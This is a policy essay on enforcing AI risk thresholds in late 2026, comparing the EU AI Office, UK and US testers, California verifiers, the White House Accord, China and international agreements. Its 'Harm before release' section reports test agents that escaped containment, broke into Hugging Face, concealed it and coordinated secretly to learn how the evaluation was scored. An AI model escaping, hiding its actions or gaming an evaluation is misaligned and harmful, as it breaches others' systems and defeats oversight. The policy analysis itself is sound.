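Suppose a law had required Anthropic to prove that its research was accelerating by less than a factor of two. It couldn't have done so with the August report, which gave a central estimate just under two and a wide margin of error. Under the law, the threshold would have counted as crossed in mid-August, almost three months before the company said so in its filing. Anthropic would then have had to show an outside body that it could contain the resulting risks before it continued, regardless of what its rivals were doing, and it couldn't have rewritten the threshold in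 the meantime.

That might not have led to a pause. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, and a regulator that saw the same private evidence might well have let the company continue. A doubling of research speed is a warning sign, but nobody has worked out what probability of disaster it corresponds to. A precautionary rule would need that estimate, which no developer's framework yet provides.

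## Which bodies could enforce a threshold, when, and on whom

An outside body could have held Anthropic to a legal threshold in August 2026 only if it had seen the private version of the company's risk report, understood the evidence and been free to refuse permission. An enforcer therefore needs access to the model and the developer's records, staff who can test the claims, independence from the company, and legal power to delay or stop a release. No existing body had all four in early December 2026. The ratings below are rough judgements.

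| Body | Access | Skilled staff | Independence | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Can compel it | Growing, but few for the job | Strong, though exposed to trade threats | Can restrict or withdraw a model; does not approve releases |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Strong | Strong, but needs companies' goodwill | None |
| US government testers | Voluntary | Good | Answer to an administration that prefers cooperation | None |
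| California's private verifiers | Depends on rules due in 2027 | Small pool | Subject to state standards | None; they make recommendations |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whatever the company grants | Depends on the firm | Weak, since the company hires them | None |

### The European Commission

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that grow stronger in steps. The office can first demand documents, such as test results and risk reports. If these aren't enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then tell the developer to comply with the law or add safeguards.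 *Article 93* (European Commission), which sets out this last power, also allows it to have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. That is still less than the $2 billion the company in the earlier invented example expected to make from a single release. A fine alone might not deter such a company, but an order to withdraw the model would also cut off the profit.

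A developer sends the Commission a report before releasing a model but, unlike a drug company, doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission can require extra safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A model with inconclusive test results would therefore probably stay on sale, whereas a precautionary rule would keep it off the market. The Commission also has no public risk threshold to enforce, so it can only dispute whether a provider's own criteria, and the reasoning behind them, are good enough.

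Access to models used to be a serious problem. The EU asked for months to see Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Since August, a company can be fined solely for blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers.

Staffing is harder to fix. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency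 requirements* (2026). The channel could matter as much as the extra staff, because employees see evidence that a regulator wouldn't know to ask for.

The first serious test of these powers concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). It asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic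 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

An investigation may take longer than a model stays on sale. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also points out that a developer can answer a complaint about one model by saying it has shut that model down and now uses a different one. He suggests that regulators consider measures such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem.

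The Commission's most promising power for enforcing thresholds may be its ability to make a developer's commitments legally binding, and close the matter, when the developer offers them to address a systemic risk. A company that had promised in its framework to stop at a certain level of danger could then no longer drop the promise when a rival caught up. But the company would have to offer the commitment first, presumably because it feared a worse outcome.

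### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Among other things, the institute checks whether models can help with biological weapons or hacking, and how easily people can get round their safeguards. It is probably the most experienced government tester of frontier models, but no law entitles it to see a model or delay its release.

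Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the leading AI developers, but the party has not introduced it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not done so by October. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

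Onwurah also questioned the independence of ARIA, a government agency that funds research, in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was to take a lobbying role at Anthropic while he continued to chair ARIA. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA doesn't test models for safety, but any body that does has to recruit from the same small group of people.

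Companies may show a tester without legal powers things they would hide from a regulator. Britain could keep that advantage by leaving the institute as a tester and giving the decision on deployment to somebody else, such as the government under the committee's proposed power to halt deployment. American aviation works somewhat like this. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the FAA decides what to require. Even then, companies would probably be less open with the institute if they knew its results could block a launch.

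The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in 2025. It has mostly tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 led to a broader framework, under which companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. A company can decline the test, or release the model even after a bad result.

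Thirty days is enough for capability tests and attempts to get past the safeguards, but not for a trial like the one with 153 novices, which took eight weeks in the laboratory after months of preparation. Goryachev also lists a classified threshold as part of the framework. Secrecy may stop attackers from learning which abilities worry officials most, but it also prevents voters from judging the threshold.

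### Private verifiers and who pays them

California is trying to build a private profession of AI verifiers. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. The verifiers will examine models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them, but they can't order developers to do anything.

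The California order that followed gives a state agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers, and until 1 December 2027 to finish preparing for the auditor law and begin applying it. The order also asks officials to study whether verifiers should work inside developers' laboratories, check the developers' frameworks and risk assessments, and confirm that the proposed shutdown mechanism works.

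The order doesn't settle who pays. If a developer chooses and pays its own verifier, one that finds serious problems may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. AB 1405's standards on independence and integrity are meant to guard against this pressure, and Illinois partly removes it by requiring that the auditor's fee be the same whatever it finds. But a developer can still choose an easier auditor next time. A stronger arrangement would have developers pay into a fund, which the state would use to hire a verifier and assign it to each company. New York already charges developers for the cost of its new office, so the funding part has a precedent.

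An independent verifier is also of little use without access. A certified verifier working on the terms METR had at Anthropic would see only what the company chose to show it. A state could make access a condition of selling a model and let the verifier send its unredacted findings to officials in confidence.

Experts supported outside audits well before the incidents of 2026. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on how well 27 safety measures would work against four kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction and disruption of critical services. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce it. Support was lower, at 51% to 78%, for third-party thresholds that would immediately halt development or deployment when a model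 crossed them. Almost all of them thought both measures were technically feasible.

The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, all of which are in doubt. Only about six participants worked in industry, and the lead author works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. The results are good evidence that specialists consider audits worthwhile in principle, but they can't show that today's auditors would catch a dangerous model. Support for automatic halts seems to depend on the question asked, since the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey were evenly balanced on them.

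### The White House Accord

The main federal step has been a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in late September 2026. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

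The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

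The controls are aimed at the right problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies will write the standards themselves. Much as under the Illinois law, an auditor could therefore confirm that a company met its own minimum without anyone having asked whether that minimum was high enough.

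In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring almost anyone. The administration was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, and officials also wrote a standard for the auditors to apply, the same auditors could become much more useful.

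### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents in an environment meant to be sealed. The agents escaped to the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim was probably to learn how the evaluation was scored.

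The harm came from a safety test, so a rule that applied only to release would not have prevented it. There have been similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during testing, and in September Google said the same of a Gemini model. Soares adds that, according to the Commission, OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the AI Act about an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

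Developers now run so many tests that even a rare failure becomes likely. Suppose one test run in 100,000 ends with an agent escaping its test environment, and a developer carries out 200,000 runs before release. The developer should expect two escapes, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. A regulator that examined only finished products would not begin its review until after these runs.

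It is unclear whether European law covers such cases. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The Commission maintains that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines base this reading on two recitals. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so the exemption remains an obstacle to the Commission's reading.

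Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market. The phrase "real-world conditions" most naturally describes a test that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside, though one could argue that an agent loose on the internet is by definition operating in such conditions.

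The two positions may be partly compatible. A company that sells a model could be required to have managed the model's risks since training began, while a model that never left the company would stay exempt. On that reading, the Commission's case is stronger if the escaped agents ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe. The Next Web reported that one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship. The exemption would still leave a large gap, because a developer could use its most dangerous model for its own research for years without any obligation to the regulator.

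Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs but lacks the resources and political backing to use them. If the courts disagreed about the powers, legislators would have to amend the exemption.

### Thresholds on training and internal deployment

The July break-in is only one reason to set thresholds earlier. A thief can steal a model as soon as its weights exist. A model that speeds up AI research has its main effect inside the company, so Anthropic's threshold for automated research has little to do with customers. Developers also give agents access to their own code and computers, which ordinary users never get, so a model can be more dangerous inside the company than after its release.

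The difficulty is that developers have to run a model to find out what it can do. A rule that demanded full proof of safety before the first run would be impossible to meet. A workable version would ask for different proof at each stage:

- Before a large training run, the developer would forecast the model's abilities and show that it could protect the weights.
- Before testing for dangerous abilities, it would show that the test environment could contain a model somewhat more capable than the one it expected.
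- Before giving the model wide access to its own systems, it would show that its monitoring could detect and stop unauthorised actions.
- Before release, it would present the full safety case.

The risk that a model escapes during testing might be easier to check than the risk of releasing it. An inspector can look for connections between the test environment and the internet, count past escapes and hire hackers to look for a way out, without estimating how many terrorists there are. A regulator could limit the chance of an escape per year of testing and revise the limit as incidents occurred. Any estimate of that chance would still be uncertain for a new model, which might find a route that every human hacker had missed.

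Developers can reasonably object that this would involve officials in their research. A company might run thousands of experiments a week, and requiring a permit for each would halt all research, including safety research. The rule would have to apply only to a few large steps, such as a new generation of models or a substantial increase in what agents may do unsupervised. Amodei's proposed law includes something similar, with risk assessments for new training runs and internal uses. Companies might also test less if testing brought more scrutiny than not testing, so the rule should treat an untested model at least as strictly as one with bad results.

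### Open-weight models

The Commission's power to recall a model is fully effective only if the developer can get the model back. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission could make the developer take down its own copy and could press hosting sites to remove theirs, but it couldn't reach copies on private computers. It might also persuade cloud companies to stop running the model. That would inconvenience people without powerful hardware, but a well-funded attacker would probably have its own.

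Rules are even harder to enforce against people who modify an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is more than 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who made the model dangerous would generally have none of a provider's duties.

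A threshold for open-weight models therefore has to apply before publication, and the safety case has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. One of the measures in Uuk and colleagues' survey would require developers to offer a model through their own service, to a growing number of users, before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer could watch for misuse and still withdraw the model. The evidence would be imperfect, because a patient attacker could wait for the weights.

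### Developers abroad

According to the European Commission's guidance, European rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The AI Office can therefore question OpenAI or DeepSeek as readily as a French company. Enforcement works best when the developer has European customers to lose. A company that gives away its weights and has no European office or revenue could ignore a fine, and a ban would have little effect on its users.

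Foreign governments can also discourage enforcement by threatening economic retaliation. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. Even if the Commission could legally withdraw an American model, it might hesitate if a tariff on European cars was likely to follow.

China is closer to a precautionary requirement than Europe or the United States in one respect, because a public body has set a pass rate that developers must meet before launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard had them test their models on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of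 the answers had to be acceptable.

The Chinese tests, however, mostly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, so a model could pass them all and still substantially help a bioterrorist. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They would not have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and they give little protection to foreigners who download Chinese weights.

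Chinese institutions have begun to address catastrophic risks in other documents. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A government-backed governance framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. Both frameworks are guidance, and the Future of Life Institute found no public frameworks from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that such guidance had not yet changed what the main developers publish.

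### What an international agreement would add

A strict country can do little about the risk that a permissive one allows. Suppose three countries each hold the yearly risk of a global catastrophe from their developers' models to 1 in 100,000, and a fourth allows 1 in 1,000. The total is

3 × 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00103

The total would fall by 96% if the fourth, most permissive country adopted the same limit as the three careful ones, but by only 3% if those three banned their models altogether. An agreement that included that country would therefore reduce the total far more than any further tightening by the others, even if the common limit was looser than the careful countries wanted.

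It would also weaken the argument that nobody can stop while rivals go ahead, which governments make about China and developers make about each other. But each government would need some assurance that the others were complying. Released models are fairly easy to check, since anyone can buy access or download them. Outsiders can't see training or internal deployment, so verifying those would require inspectors in the laboratories or close monitoring of large data centres. Governments that use the same models for military work would be very reluctant to allow either.

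Common methods of measurement are more achievable. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is working on common ways to test and document models, according to Christoph. Regulators could then save scarce staff time by using one another's results, as aviation authorities do when they accept much of each other's work on a new aircraft. They would still need to be able to check for themselves. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again because they no longer wanted to rely on the FAA's.

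Governments could also agree to warn each other quickly when an AI system escapes and attacks computers abroad. They could do this without agreeing on what level of risk is acceptable. In October 2026, about three months after the first disclosures, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's breaches had hit any organisations in the EU.
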